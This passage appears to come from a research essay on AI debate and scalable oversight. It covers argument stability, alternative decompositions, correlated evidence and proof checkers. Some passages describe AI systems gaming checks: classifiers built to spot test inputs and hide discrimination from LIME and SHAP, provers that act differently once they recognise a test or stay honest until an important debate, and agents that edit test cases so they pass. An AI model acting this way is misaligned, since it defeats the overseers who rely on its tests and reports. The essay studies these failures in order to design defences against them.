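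Existing experiments may overstate how reliable judges will be in future. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalyzed earlier work in which simple methods seemed to help people supervise AI models. They concluded that the evaluators probably succeeded partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

Training can also make the judge's weaknesses matter more. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, including Irving (2026), discuss using AI agents for AI safety research. They warn that much of this research consists of tasks with no clear standard of success, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They argue that training pressure will concentrate the agents' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch, and that this could happen even if no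 agent is trying to deceive anyone.

They also warn that people may combine correct research results into an overconfident safety assessment. In their view, existing protocols such as debate may fail because they have no good way to combine correlated evidence. A fixed worst-case multiplier avoids this overconfidence only if the rule is valid and the error rates are trustworthy.

A tester can check whether wording biases the judges by letting the opponent reword each subclaim without changing its meaning, then showing the two versions to different judges. If the judges disagree consistently, they are responding to the wording. The test can't detect a bias that affects both versions equally. Irving gives the example of people who love to be optimistic that a new safety scheme might work. They would probably approve of the scheme in either wording.

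### Who recalculates the conclusion

A stability test changes some answers and recalculates the conclusion. In both protocols, a public rule determines the conclusion from the answers, so an ordinary program can calculate it. A free-form argument has no such rule, so a tester may ask the AI system that wrote it whether the conclusion would still hold. If the system can tell that it is being tested, it can answer differently than it otherwise would.

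In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed that this is possible with much simpler systems. LIME and SHAP are methods for explaining a classifier's decision about a person. They run the classifier on altered copies of the person's data to estimate how much each feature, such as age or income, contributed to the decision.

The team built classifiers in three parts. One part made decisions purely by race or gender, and another used only a harmless feature. The third was a detector trained to distinguish real data from altered copies. It sent real people's data to the discriminatory part and altered copies to the harmless one, so the explanation methods mostly analyzed harmless behavior.

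The researchers tested this on data about 6,172 criminal defendants, 1,994 communities and 1,000 loan applicants. The table gives results for the versions with a single harmless feature, using cases that the researchers had held back from training:

| Data | LIME no longer ranked race or gender first | SHAP no longer ranked race or gender first | Decisions unchanged in the version built to fool SHAP |
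|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Loan applicants | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The versions built to fool LIME made exactly the same decisions as the original discriminatory classifiers. SHAP was harder to fool, especially when the harmless part used two features instead of one. With two features, race lost first place in SHAP's rankings in only 67% of the defendant cases and 71% of the community cases.

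Success depended on how well the detector distinguished altered data from real data. When it couldn't do this well enough, both methods correctly identified race as the most important feature. LIME became very vulnerable once the detector's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, exceeded 0.8. SHAP began to fail at about 0.45, but more gradually.

*Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) describes attacks that exploit similar weaknesses in other explanation methods, including a new attack on partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average prediction changes with one feature. Explanations can also be unreliable without an attack. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) notes that LIME is unstable by design, because it generates a new set of altered copies each time it runs, and that correlated features can distort SHAP's results.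 Researchers have also worked on defenses, and *SHLIME* (2025) directly addresses the attack by Slack and colleagues.

These experiments show that a test can fail completely if the system being tested supplies the answers and can recognize altered inputs. An argument in which a tester has reversed 17 of 66 answers may be easy to recognize as altered. The experiments don't show that a language model would deceive a tester this way in a debate, because Slack and colleagues built the deception deliberately and their classifiers worked on tables of data.

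The safest solution is to calculate the conclusion outside the prover, with a rule that everyone can inspect. If only a model can evaluate the argument, the tester should use a separate model that hasn't seen the original, and mix altered arguments with real ones that look similar. A separate copy of the prover may not be enough, since it could have learned the same way of recognizing tests.

### Questions for the judge

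1. Could the claim be false even if every subclaim were true? The opponent should have a chance to describe such a case before the judge approves the decomposition.
2. Who decided what belongs on the list, and what did they leave out?
3. Which assumptions does the rule need? The judge should settle the ones that are easy to check and have the prover list the others.
4. Does the verdict change if someone merges or splits the subclaims without changing the evidence?
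5. If an essential assumption were almost certainly false, would confidence in the claim collapse? If it wouldn't, the formula is wrong.
6. Does the rule treat the subclaims as independent evidence, and what reason is there to think they are?
7. Would the judge give the same answer if the opponent had worded the subclaim?
8. Is this a subject on which most people would make the same mistake?
9. Who worked out the conclusion after the tester changed the answers, and could they have known it was a test?

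## Comparing several decompositions of the same claim

A judge who suspects that a decomposition leaves something out can ask for another decomposition of the same claim and compare the two. Someone has to write the new version, and someone has to approve its rule. Whether this extra work is worth doing depends mostly on how sure the judge is that the prover's own rule is valid.

### When one stable decomposition is enough

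If the rule is valid, a debate needs only one stable decomposition. In the sampling protocol of Li and colleagues, an honest prover wins with any one tree that stays within the limit, even if every other known argument for the claim is fragile. A dishonest prover gains little by searching for a favorable tree, because every tree that passes the test gives at least a 1/ρ^d chance of catching a false claim.

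Suppose 66 of 99 trials support the claim that a drug works, which gives a fractional block sensitivity of 3.9. The claim also follows from a chain of 100 laboratory findings that must all hold, which gives a fractional block sensitivity of 100. Rejecting the claim because the chain is fragile would be a mistake, since the trials support it just as well whether or not someone has written the chain down.

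The judge can skip the comparison if a program can check the rule, as it can when a prover divides the numbers up to *N* into intervals. For most claims about medicine or software, a person has to decide whether the rule is valid, and a different decomposition gives that person something to compare it with.

### Scoring by the most stable or the least stable version

A designer might want to calculate the stability of several versions and give the claim the best score or the worst one. Neither works.

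If the best score counts, the prover can always find a version with a low value, because any claim follows from a single subclaim that restates it. That decomposition has a valid rule and a value of 1, so every claim, true or false, gets the best possible score. A designer can exclude restatements by requiring subclaims that the judge can settle. But counting the best score still rewards omissions, because leaving out a necessary assumption lowers the value by 1. If a prover drafts twenty versions and submits the one with the lowest value, that version will tend to be the one that leaves out the most.

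If the worst score counts, an opponent can defeat any true claim. Suppose a program handles every customer's record correctly. An opponent can divide the customers by the first letter of their surname, which gives 26 subclaims that must all hold and a score of 26. Dividing them by the first two letters gives a score of 676. Both rules are valid and all the subclaims are true, but 676 is far above any practical limit.

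The opponent can do this even when a claim has no natural parts. Let *C* be the claim and *A* any unrelated statement. *C* is true exactly when "*C* or *A*" and "*C* or not *A*" are both true. Ten unrelated statements have 1,024 combinations of true and false, and the opponent can write a subclaim of the form "either *C* is true or this combination does not occur" for each one. All 1,024 subclaims hold if *C* is true, and exactly one fails if *C* is false, so the rule "all must hold" is valid and the value is 1,024. Dishonest provers use much the same trick to hide the error in a false claim.

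Taking an average of the scores would not help, since either side could move the average by submitting more versions.

A stability value therefore describes an argument, not the claim it supports. The judge should keep testing the argument the prover offers, and use other versions to check whether its rule leaves something out.

### What people overlook when they read one list

Psychologists have studied how well people notice that a list is incomplete. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) used an engineering diagram that resembles a decomposition, the *fault tree*, which sorts the things that could go wrong with a system into branches. The study's tree dealt with a car that fails to start. Its versions had between four and eight branches and differed in three aspects of their structure.

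In one test, experienced mechanics imagined 100 cases of a car that wouldn't start and estimated how many belonged to each branch of a tree of possible causes. The full tree had seven branches: battery charge, starting system, ignition system, fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and all other problems. Another group saw a tree that lacked three of the major branches.

Anyone who noticed that the shorter tree lacked three branches should have moved the cases from those branches into "all other problems". For example, if readers of the full tree put 40 cases in the three branches and 5 in "all other problems", readers of the shorter tree should put 45 in "all other problems". But Fischhoff and colleagues found that people were quite insensitive to what the tree left out.

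They also found that adding detail to the whole tree or to some of its branches had only small effects. Splitting a branch in two had a clearer effect, leading people to judge that set of problems more important. A prover could exploit both tendencies by dividing a minor risk into two subclaims and leaving out a major risk.

Later researchers found the same neglect of missing branches. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible explanations. Roughly, people may fail to think of the missing causes (availability), count them under the remaining branches (ambiguity), or trust the tree's author to have listed everything important (credibility).

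These explanations call for different remedies. If the missing causes simply don't come to mind, someone else's list can supply them. If readers stretch the remaining branches to cover the missing causes, the tree needs more precise labels. If readers trust the author too much, the judge needs a reminder that the prover has a stake in the verdict.

In an experiment reported in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but they still didn't fully allow for the missing branches. This is a little discouraging for debate, which is meant for questions on which the judge is not an expert.

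A judge in a debate would have an advantage over the people in these studies, because the opponent has a reason to point out gaps. But an opponent who starts by reading the prover's list may overlook the same things as the judge. Anyone writing another decomposition should therefore do so before seeing the prover's.

### How far the choice of model can move a result

Fischhoff and colleagues measured readers' mistakes. Eliaz, Spiegler and Weiss (2019), in *Cheating with (Recursive) Models*, calculated how wrong a result can be when the author chooses the structure and the audience makes no arithmetic mistakes. They imagine an analyst who wants to show that two variables are strongly correlated. The analyst can't alter the data but can choose which other variables to include in the model and how to connect them.

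In their example, a drug company wants to show that a higher dose of its new drug improves ten-year survival. Nobody can measure that directly for ten years. But a short experiment can measure how the dose affects some biological marker, and past patients' records show how the marker relates to survival. The analyst fits a regression to each link and multiplies the two correlations:

estimated correlation = (dose with marker) × (marker with survival)

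This is correct only if the dose gives no further information about survival once the marker is known. The company can choose from many markers, so it can pick one that makes the product large.

The debater can achieve only a limited effect with one marker. If dose and survival are uncorrelated, the squares of the dose-marker and marker-survival correlations can add up to at most 1. The product of the two correlations is therefore at most 0.5, which it reaches when each is about 0.71.

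Longer chains allow larger errors. For a true correlation *r* and a model with *n* variables in total, Eliaz and colleagues prove that the largest correlation the analyst can report is

[cos(arccos(r) / (n − 1))]^(n − 1)

We can picture a correlation as the cosine of an angle between two variables, so that uncorrelated variables are at 90 degrees. One intermediate variable divides this into two steps of 45 degrees. Each step has a correlation of 0.71, and the product is 0.5. Nine intermediate variables give ten steps of 9 degrees, each with a correlation of 0.988, and the product is 0.88. The formula gives these limits:

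| Intermediate variables | Largest estimate if the true correlation is 0 | Largest estimate if the true correlation is −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| 9 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

With enough variables, an analyst can report a correlation close to 1 whatever the truth is.

Eliaz and colleagues searched a World Health Organization database of countries to see whether real data allow this. The correlation between urban population and liver cancer deaths among men was 0.05. Using coal consumption as the intermediate variable raised the estimate to 0.43 and suggested a plausible story in which cities burn more coal and the coal causes cancer. The false correlations were modest when the analyst could choose from only ten intermediate variables, but came close to the limit of 0.5 when there were hundreds.

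The analyst in these examples reports everything correctly, and each regression is accurate because the theory assumes an unlimited and unbiased sample. The mistake is in the assumption that connects the regressions, which plays the same role as the aggregation rule in a debate. Varying the numbers wouldn't reveal this mistake. At the one-marker limit, lowering either correlation by 10% changes the estimate only from 0.50 to 0.45, though the true value is 0.

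If an analyst chose the intermediate variable to get a desired answer, another analyst's model might reveal it. Someone who chose the variable for a different reason would probably get a much lower estimate, and the difference would show how much the estimate depends on that choice. Asking the original analyst for another model would be less useful, since a database with hundreds of variables may well contain several that give the desired answer.

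Simple checks by the audience also help. The limits in the table assume that the model has to reproduce each variable's average and spread, and even a lay audience might notice if these were wrong. With three variables, an analyst who doesn't have to pass this check can get close to 0.71 instead of 0.5.

These are worst cases for one family of models. They show what an analyst could get away with, but not how often analysts do this.

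### The dispute over extreme bounds

Economists have tried to solve this problem by reporting results from many models instead of one. In the 1980s, Edward Leamer promoted a method called *extreme bounds analysis*. The analyst chooses the effect to estimate and sorts the other variables into those that every regression must include and those that are doubtful. The analyst then drops the doubtful variables or combines them in different ways, and reports the highest and lowest estimates that result. If the range is wide enough to change the conclusion, the conclusion is fragile.

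The sorting matters a great deal. Here is a constructed example in which an analyst estimates how much a training course raises hourly pay and could control for workers' age, their region, both or neither:

| Controls in the regression | Estimated effect on hourly pay |
|---|---|
| Neither | $2.00 |
| Age | $1.50 |
| Region | −$0.30 |
| Age and region | $1.20 |

If both controls are doubtful, the estimates range from −$0.30 to $2.00, and the analyst can't even say whether the course helps. If the analyst decides that every regression must include age, they range from $1.20 to $1.50 and the result looks solid. (Leamer's method also allows weighted combinations of the doubtful variables, which can widen the range further.)

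Thomas Cooley and Stephen LeRoy used extreme bounds to study the demand for money. In response, McAleer, Pagan and Volker (1985) objected in *What Will Take the Con Out of Econometrics?* that the bounds come from highly arbitrary restrictions on the model. McAleer and Pagan, in a discussion paper with the same title, argued that this arbitrariness exactly parallels the selective reporting the method was supposed to replace. They also showed that the bounds depend only on a standard statistic for testing whether variables can be dropped from a regression, and concluded that the method adds no information to traditional methods.

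The example shows why this objection is serious. The estimate of −$0.30 comes from a regression that leaves out age. If age affects pay, that regression is wrong, and an analyst who insists on including age is improving the test. But an analyst who wants a solid-looking result would make the same choice, and a reader can't tell from the bounds which motive the analyst had.

Leamer replied in 1985 that "a fragile inference is not worth taking seriously" and that other sciences routinely check for fragility. He added that economists already did so informally when a result mattered enough. After Isaac Ehrlich claimed in 1975 to have shown that capital punishment deters murder, other researchers found that the result depended on which variables and observations he included. Cooley and LeRoy (1986) also responded to the critics, in a reply also titled *What Will Take the Con Out of Econometrics?*

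The critics were right that a range of results across many models still depends on what its author holds fixed. A prover who supplied ten decompositions could leave the same assumption out of all of them, and their agreement would then be no evidence for the claim. Leamer's example suggests a partial solution, which is to let someone other than the prover choose the decompositions, as Ehrlich's critics chose which changes to try.

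### Why the answer depends on the description

Halpern and Koller prove in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference* that any method of calculating confidence that gives the same answer however a problem is described lets us conclude very little.

Some methods start with statements about probabilities and draw conclusions beyond what strictly follows from them. A well-known example is *maximum entropy*, which spreads probability as evenly as the known facts allow. If we know nothing about an object, this method gives a probability of 1/2 that it is colorful. But if we define "colorful" as "red, blue or green" and treat each color as a separate statement that can be true or false, there are eight combinations, seven of which make the object colorful, so the same method gives 7/8.

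The choice of categories can also turn a fact about flying into a conclusion about how common birds are. Suppose we know only that half of all birds fly. If we describe things as birds or not and as flying or not, there are four equally likely combinations, and the probability that something is a bird is 1/2. If we instead use the categories "flying bird", "other bird" and "not a bird", there are three equally likely categories, and the probability is 2/3.

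Halpern and Koller call a method *representation independent* if its conclusions survive every translation that preserves the logical relations between statements. They prove two main results about such methods:

- If all the known facts are certainties, the method can say almost nothing about a statement that those facts leave open. The strongest conclusion it can reach is that the statement's probability lies somewhere between 0 and 1.
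- The method can't assume by default that unrelated statements are independent. The proof requires only that the method can accept basic facts, such as that a probability lies in a given range.

Suppose the method gives "colorful" a probability α, strictly between 0 and 1, when we know nothing about an object. We could have used the word "red" instead, so "red" must also get α, and so must "blue" and "green". If an object can have only one of these colors, the probability that it has any of them is 3α. But "red, blue or green" is just another description of "colorful", so that probability must also be α. Then 3α = α, which requires α to be 0 and contradicts the starting assumption.

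They also consider a stricter condition, *robustness*. A robust method never changes its conclusions when someone adds information that logically puts no new restriction on the original problem. They prove that, under three mild assumptions about what information the method accepts, a robust method can conclude essentially nothing beyond what logic already guarantees.

The theorems don't directly apply to fractional block sensitivity, because it isn't a method for inferring probabilities. It does depend on the decomposition, but the example of customers' surnames is enough to show that.

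They do apply to methods that calculate a claim's probability by assuming its subclaims are independent. This is why a tester got 0.896 from three copies of one speed measurement but would have got 0.8 from a single copy. As long as the formula assumes independence by default, no improvement to it can remove this dependence on wording.

The worst-case limit on errors avoids that assumption. It is looser for the three copies (30%) than for a single speed claim (20%), but only because the calculation leaves out the fact that the copies come from one measurement. A tester who adds that fact gets 20% again. The worst-case approach therefore gives the same answer for two descriptions that contain the same information, though the prover can still decide what information to include.

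As a compromise, Halpern and Koller suggest choosing in advance which translations should make no difference. We might accept replacing "colorful" with "red, blue or green", for example, but not "red" with "sparrow". They show how to build methods that give the same answers under the chosen translations and can still draw useful conclusions.

A debate designer could similarly agree with both sides on changes that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as converting the units, reordering the subclaims, or counting three statements of one measurement as one. If such a change reverses the verdict, either the argument or the test is flawed.

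### Auditing the choice of model

Most of the questions in sensitivity auditing, the checklist for policy models described in the first section, make sense for a decomposition too. An auditor could add these to the previous section's questions for the judge:

- Does the decomposition answer the question that the judge cares about?

- Has the prover made any uncertainty look smaller or larger than the evidence justifies?
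- How would someone who rejects the conclusion have divided the claim?
- Does the argument use numbers or technical language to discourage questions?

The first question can expose a problem that neither a stability test nor another decomposition would reveal. Suppose a prover uses a complete list of a drug's trials to show that most found a benefit. Any number of stable decompositions could confirm this. But a doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drug needs to know whether the benefit outweighs the side effects, and the claim does not cover side effects.

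The quality of an audit depends on the people who carry it out, and they can't audit every debate in a training run. Designers could have them audit a few important claims and the aggregation rules that many debates share, since a flaw in one rule would affect every debate that uses it.

### Who should write the other version

The prover knows the argument best, so it is the obvious choice to write a second decomposition, but it can leave the same assumption out of both. The judge usually doesn't understand the subject well enough to write one. The opponent has a reason to look for gaps, but also a reason to invent them.

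The best person to write an alternative decomposition is probably someone who gains nothing from either verdict. This writer should see the claim and the available evidence but not the prover's decomposition. A designer could reward the writer for including each assumption that the prover left out and the judge later accepts as necessary. The opponent can then use the new decomposition to argue that the prover's has a gap.

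If the writer is another AI system, it should differ from the prover as much as possible. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 10% chance that the prover's rule is invalid. An independent writer would produce a conflicting version 60% of the time if the rule is invalid and 10% of the time if it is valid. A copy of the prover has many of the same blind spots, so it would produce one only 15% of the time if the rule is invalid. The judge should then update as follows:

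| Writer | Chance the rule is invalid if the versions agree | Chance the rule is invalid if they conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5% | 40% |
| Copy of the prover | 9% | 14% |

These rates are invented, and nobody seems to have measured them for AI systems. But they illustrate why agreement between two copies of one model should barely reassure a judge. They also show why a judge should investigate a conflict rather than reject the claim, since the prover's rule is more likely valid than not even when the conflict is with the independent writer.

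The judge can limit the work by asking for another decomposition only at the top of the tree, because nothing lower down can repair an invalid first rule. A gap further down can still lead the judge to accept a false claim, so comparisons at other levels may be worthwhile for important claims.

### How to read a disagreement

Two decompositions can differ in their stability, in the subclaims they list, or in their conclusions.

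A difference in stability alone means very little. If two versions both conclude that the claim is true, but one has a value of 4 and the other 676, the fragile version gives no reason to doubt the stable one.

Differences in the subclaims can matter even if the conclusions agree. For each subclaim that appears in only one version, the judge should ask whether the other version's conclusion could be wrong if that subclaim were false. If so, the prover should add it to the other version's subclaims, and the opponent should test that decomposition again. Otherwise, the two versions may be separate lines of evidence for the same claim, which favors the prover.

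If two versions reach opposite conclusions, at least one contains a wrong answer or an invalid rule, because valid rules with correct answers can't disagree about the same claim. The sampling protocol can help determine which version is wrong. Each writer acts as the prover for their own version, under the same limit on fractional block sensitivity. The opponent therefore also gains no advantage from writing a needlessly fragile version, because that version would fail the stability test and would not contradict the claim in any case.

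In the drug trial example from the previous section, the prover truthfully reports that 66 of the 99 published trials found a benefit. This version has a value of 3.9. Another writer searches the trial registries, finds 200 trials, and truthfully reports that only 76 found a benefit. In this second version, 25 of the 124 negative answers would have to be wrong to produce a majority in favor, so its value is 124/25, or just under 5.

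With a limit of 5 and one round of debate, both versions pass. If both rules were valid, one of the writers would be defending a wrong conclusion and would lose at least a fifth of the runs, so that writer would have less than a 5% chance of getting through 14 runs without a loss. But both writers have answered every subclaim correctly, so neither ever loses. After 14 runs of each version without a loss, the judge has good reason to think that one of the rules is invalid.

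The judge can then compare the lists and see that the prover's list omits 101 trials. The prover may have a good reason for omitting them, for example if they tested a different drug. If it doesn't, the judge should reject its rule.

This diagnosis depends on the judges answering the final questions correctly. If they share a bias, they could accept one writer's false answers, and both versions could survive even though both rules are valid. The judge should therefore have other people recheck a sample of the answers before concluding that a rule is invalid.

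## Handling true claims whose known arguments fail the test

For some true claims, every known decomposition is fragile. Mathematical proofs are the clearest case. A proof with 100 steps, all necessary, has a fractional block sensitivity of 100. The calculation uses only the rule and the prover's stated answers, so a false theorem's supposed proof with 99 correct steps and one wrong one also has a value of 100, and a limit of 4 rejects both.

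An honest prover, like a dishonest one, can sometimes get a long proof past the test by regrouping its steps into several levels. But with a limit of 4, five levels can hold at most 1,024 necessary steps, so a proof with 5,000 fails however the prover arranges it.

Rejecting a long chain of steps is sometimes right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that we should distrust arguments that depend very precisely on many imprecise judgements. In the earlier splitting example, each of the 100 steps was 99% likely to be true, but the conclusion was probably false. If each step is instead a line of algebra with a one in a million chance of error, the whole proof has at most a 0.01% chance of being wrong, yet the test still rejects it.

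### Barnes's objection

Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 forum post, Beth Barnes praised the formal work on prover-estimator debate but wrote that it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She found the paper's title, which refers to avoiding obfuscation, a bit misleading and expected the researchers to change it. The July 2026 version keeps the title, though in the abstract the researchers claim only to mitigate the problem.

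Jacob Pfau, who has worked with Irving on debate, asked Barnes for her reasons. He suggested that she might already have known that obfuscation threatens only completeness, or might have thought the estimator in the soundness theorem took too much computation to matter in practice. Barnes replied that she had always seen obfuscation as a completeness problem. A judge can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. Her original post asked for a way to tell a certain class of honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and she doesn't think the new protocol solves the examples in that post.

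She is right, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues say much the same in the 2026 version. Their protocol can't distinguish true arguments from false ones when the decomposition is unstable, so it rejects both. Their addition is still useful because a judge who wants to ignore suspicious arguments needs a precise rule for identifying them.

Barnes sees hope that the problem rarely comes up in practice, either because obfuscated arguments are hard to construct for most claims or because debaters usually have a compact, stable argument for anything they know. She thinks exceptions to the second explanation are easy to find, such as Christiano's example of unsupervised translation. A model that learned to translate without seeing any translated sentences might know that a translation is right but have no short argument for it. Such cases may still be rare. Barnes also says the honest debaters in her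 human experiments may have missed stable arguments because they made too little use of independent lines of evidence.

She also hopes for a protocol that can detect when the debaters could find a flaw if one existed. In the primality example, the debaters understand enough mathematics to spot a false lemma in the proof that the primality test works, but they can't tell which interval contains a factor. A judge who knew this could trust the proof and distrust the argument from intervals, even though both are fragile.

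A designer could try to measure this ability by planting errors in copies of an argument and counting how many the opponent finds. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 50% chance that an argument contains a flaw, and the opponent finds 90% of planted flaws. If the opponent searches the real argument and finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to about 9%. If the opponent finds only 1% of planted flaws, as might happen with the intervals, the chance stays at almost 50%. This method's weakness is that a planted error may be much easier to find than one a prover chose because it was hard to find.

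Even a protocol that worked this way would leave out some true claims. Barnes points out that models may contain knowledge for which they have no argument that a human could understand.

### How strict the stability condition is

Another commenter, Thomas Kwa, asked for an example of a claim without a stable argument. Barnes replied that the definition seemed pretty strong, because it required a claim's error to be smaller than the largest error among its subclaims. This ruled out any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs all of its steps.

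She was describing the 2025 definition, which required ρ to be less than 1. Suppose a claim has two necessary subclaims, and each has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. The claim then has a 19% chance of being wrong, which is more than 10%, so even a conjunction of two subclaims failed.

The July 2026 definition allows larger values of ρ, and a conjunction of four subclaims passes if ρ is 4. Barnes's remark is therefore out of date for short conjunctions. Her broader objection still holds, because a long proof either exceeds the limit or needs many runs.

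She also wrote that stability and compactness trade off, and that what matters is how quickly the debate provides evidence about which debater is dishonest. The sampling protocol's guarantee of 1/ρ^d shows this tradeoff, since it weakens as the decompositions become more sensitive and as the tree gets deeper.

### Adding independent evidence

The 2025 preprint offered a way to make fragile arguments stable, based on John von Neumann's method for building reliable machines from unreliable parts. The judge answers several questions that bear on each step, instead of just one, and the majority answer is used.

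Suppose the judge answers 11 questions about each step and each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least six answers are:

P(majority wrong) = Σ C(11, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹¹⁻ᵏ for k from 6 to 11 ≈ 0.0003

Each step has a 0.03% chance of containing an error, so an argument with 100 necessary steps has about a 3% chance of containing at least one. With one question per step, the argument would almost certainly contain an error.

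If the 11 answers share a source and are always wrong together, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and adding more answers from the same source doesn't help. If exactly six answers are wrong whenever any are, the majority can be wrong 18% of the time. The preprint excluded both cases by requiring each answer to be very likely correct regardless of the other answers.

Even a weak connection between the answers limits what a majority vote can achieve. Suppose there are *s* answers, the error in each has variance *v*, and every pair of errors has correlation *c*. The variance of the share of wrong answers is

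v × (1 + (s − 1)c) / s

For *m* independent answers, the variance would be v/m. The *s* correlated answers therefore have the same variance as

m = s / (1 + (s − 1)c)

independent ones. As *s* grows, *m* approaches 1/c, which is 100 if the correlation is 0.01:

| Answers | Equivalent number of independent answers if the correlation is 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 11 | 10 |
| 101 | 50.5 |
| 1,001 | 91 |
| 10,001 | 99 |

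The figure of 100 understates the risk of error. If each answer is wrong 10% of the time, a majority of 100 independent answers would almost never be wrong. But a majority of a very large number of answers with a correlation of 0.01 can be wrong about 0.56% of the time, which is more often than a majority of 11 independent answers. This happens if a shared problem arises 0.56% of the time and raises every answer's chance of error to just over half.

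The forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* derives this worst case from a standard result, Cantelli's inequality. If *p* is each answer's chance of error, the limit for a large number of interchangeable answers is

cp(1 − p) / [cp(1 − p) + (½ − p)²] = 0.0009 / 0.1609 ≈ 0.0056

The post suggests estimating the correlation from past debates with the same prover and distrusting the vote if the estimate is too high. It also points out that a prover could defeat this check by arguing honestly until an important debate.

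The estimate would also require a lot of data. If two answers are each wrong 10% of the time, both are wrong 1% of the time when the errors are independent and 1.09% of the time when the errors have a correlation of 0.01. A tester would need roughly 50,000 pairs of answers to distinguish these rates with reasonable confidence, and would have to know which answers were wrong.

According to the preprint, nobody can verify independence just by asking the judge more questions. Its construction also makes safety depend on independence. An unstable decomposition normally reduces only completeness, because the protocol errs on the side of rejecting the claim. But once a majority vote replaces the original question, the debate can confirm that most of the answers favor a false step, and a judge who is wrong about independence may accept a false claim.

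Brown-Cohen and colleagues dropped the construction from the July 2026 version. Under the corrected definition, it could not have made a long proof more stable. A unanimous vote of 11 answers has a fractional block sensitivity of 11/6, so using one for each of 100 necessary steps raises the proof's value from 100 to 183. The value rises because the measure allows for errors that occur together, which the construction assumed would not happen.

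More evidence can still help if it replaces the chain of steps with an argument in which no single error can change the conclusion. For software, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a prover supply reliable tests whose results are convincing together, even if no single test is. Such an argument often supports only a weaker claim. Passing most of 99 tests is decent evidence that a program usually works, but a proof could show that it always does.

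### Sending proofs to a proof checker

If part of an argument is mathematics or code, the prover may be able to write it out for a proof checker, a program such as Lean that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. A proof with 100 necessary steps then becomes two subclaims:

- The checker accepts the proof.
- The formal statement that it proves means the same as the original claim.

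Both must hold, so the value is 2 and the argument passes under a limit of 4. Neither debater has to search for a false step. An honest debater in the primality example could have a checker verify the proof that the primality test is reliable and then run the test on *N*. The same checker would reject the dishonest debater's proof about the intervals, because one of its statements is false.

The judge still has to settle the second subclaim, which can be hard. A prover might prove that a program adds any two whole numbers correctly, even though the real program fails on numbers too large for its memory. The formal statement would be true but describe a different program. The opponent should therefore look for a case in which the formal statement holds and the original claim does not.

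The checker also has to run where the prover can't alter it. Li and colleagues note that AI systems in slightly misconfigured training environments often edit the test cases so that they always pass.

Most claims about medicine or policy can't be checked against formal rules, but they may contain calculations that can. A checker can remove those calculations from the debate and leave the judge with the parts that require judgement.

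### Raising the limit

The designer can also raise ρ to 100 so that a proof with 100 necessary steps passes. Catching a false claim with 95% probability then takes 299 runs of a one-round debate. But the judge could check all 100 steps with 100 judgements, so the higher limit is no use for an argument that consists only of necessary steps.

It is more useful when one part of a large argument is fragile and the rest is stable. Suppose a claim has 100 necessary subclaims. Each of these rests on 99 pieces of evidence, of which 66 hold, and each piece of evidence rests on 99 more in the same way. The tree has 980,100 subclaims at the bottom. If the designer allows a value of 100 at the top level and 4 at the two levels below, the guaranteed chance of catching a false claim in one run is

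1 / (100 × 4 × 4) = 1/1,600

About 4,800 runs are enough for a 95% chance. If the designer instead allows 100 at every level, the guarantee falls to one in a million, and a 95% chance requires about three million runs, more than the number of subclaims to check.

Setting a separate limit for each level therefore takes far fewer resources than raising the limit everywhere. The designer should set these limits before seeing the prover's argument, or the prover could ask for a high limit wherever it has hidden an error.

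A high limit creates a different problem in prover-estimator debate, where an honest prover's guaranteed payoff is 1/ρ^(d+1). In a three-level debate, raising ρ from 4 to 100 reduces that payoff from 1/256 to 1/100,000,000. The difference in payoff between honest and dishonest provers would then be far too small for practical training.

### Using patterns in the judge's answers

Chen and colleagues don't use an opponent, and one of their methods doesn't need a stable argument. They also report Barbara, Chiesa and Guan's result that no interactive proof with a single prover can work for every computation that consults an oracle. Roughly, if the conclusion depends on all the oracle's answers and those answers follow no pattern, the checker has to verify every one of them. A single-prover method therefore needs an assumption about either the argument or the oracle.

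The methods for robust computations assume that a small share of wrong answers can't change the argument's conclusion. In the faster version, the prover lists every question for the judge with its answer, commits to the list cryptographically without sending it, and proves that these answers lead to the claimed conclusion. The checker picks entries at random, has the prover reveal them, and puts those questions to the judge. If the conclusion can change only when more than 1% of the answers are wrong, checking about 300 entries gives a 95% chance of finding a wrong answer when such errors have changed the conclusion.

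An argument that is robust in this sense has limited fractional block sensitivity. Suppose there are 10,000 questions and no set of 100 errors can change the conclusion. Every sensitive block then has more than 100 members, so giving each question a weight of 1/100 gives every block a total weight of more than 1. The weights of all 10,000 questions add up to 100, so the fractional block sensitivity is at most 100.

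A low value doesn't show that an argument is stable, since one error about the key document could overturn an argument with a value of only 4.9. These methods also can't make a long proof stable, because a single error overturns it.

Their method for low-degree polynomials, mentioned earlier, makes an assumption about the oracle's answers instead. It works as follows:

1. The prover commits to two polynomials, one that encodes the questions the argument asks and one that encodes the answers.
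2. The prover shows that these questions and answers lead to the claimed conclusion.
3. The checker picks a random point, and the prover reveals the value of both polynomials there. One value is a question and the other is an answer.
4. The checker asks the oracle this question and compares the answers.

Two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points, so a false answer anywhere in the argument almost always causes a mismatch at the random point. This is why one question to the oracle is enough, even for a long proof.

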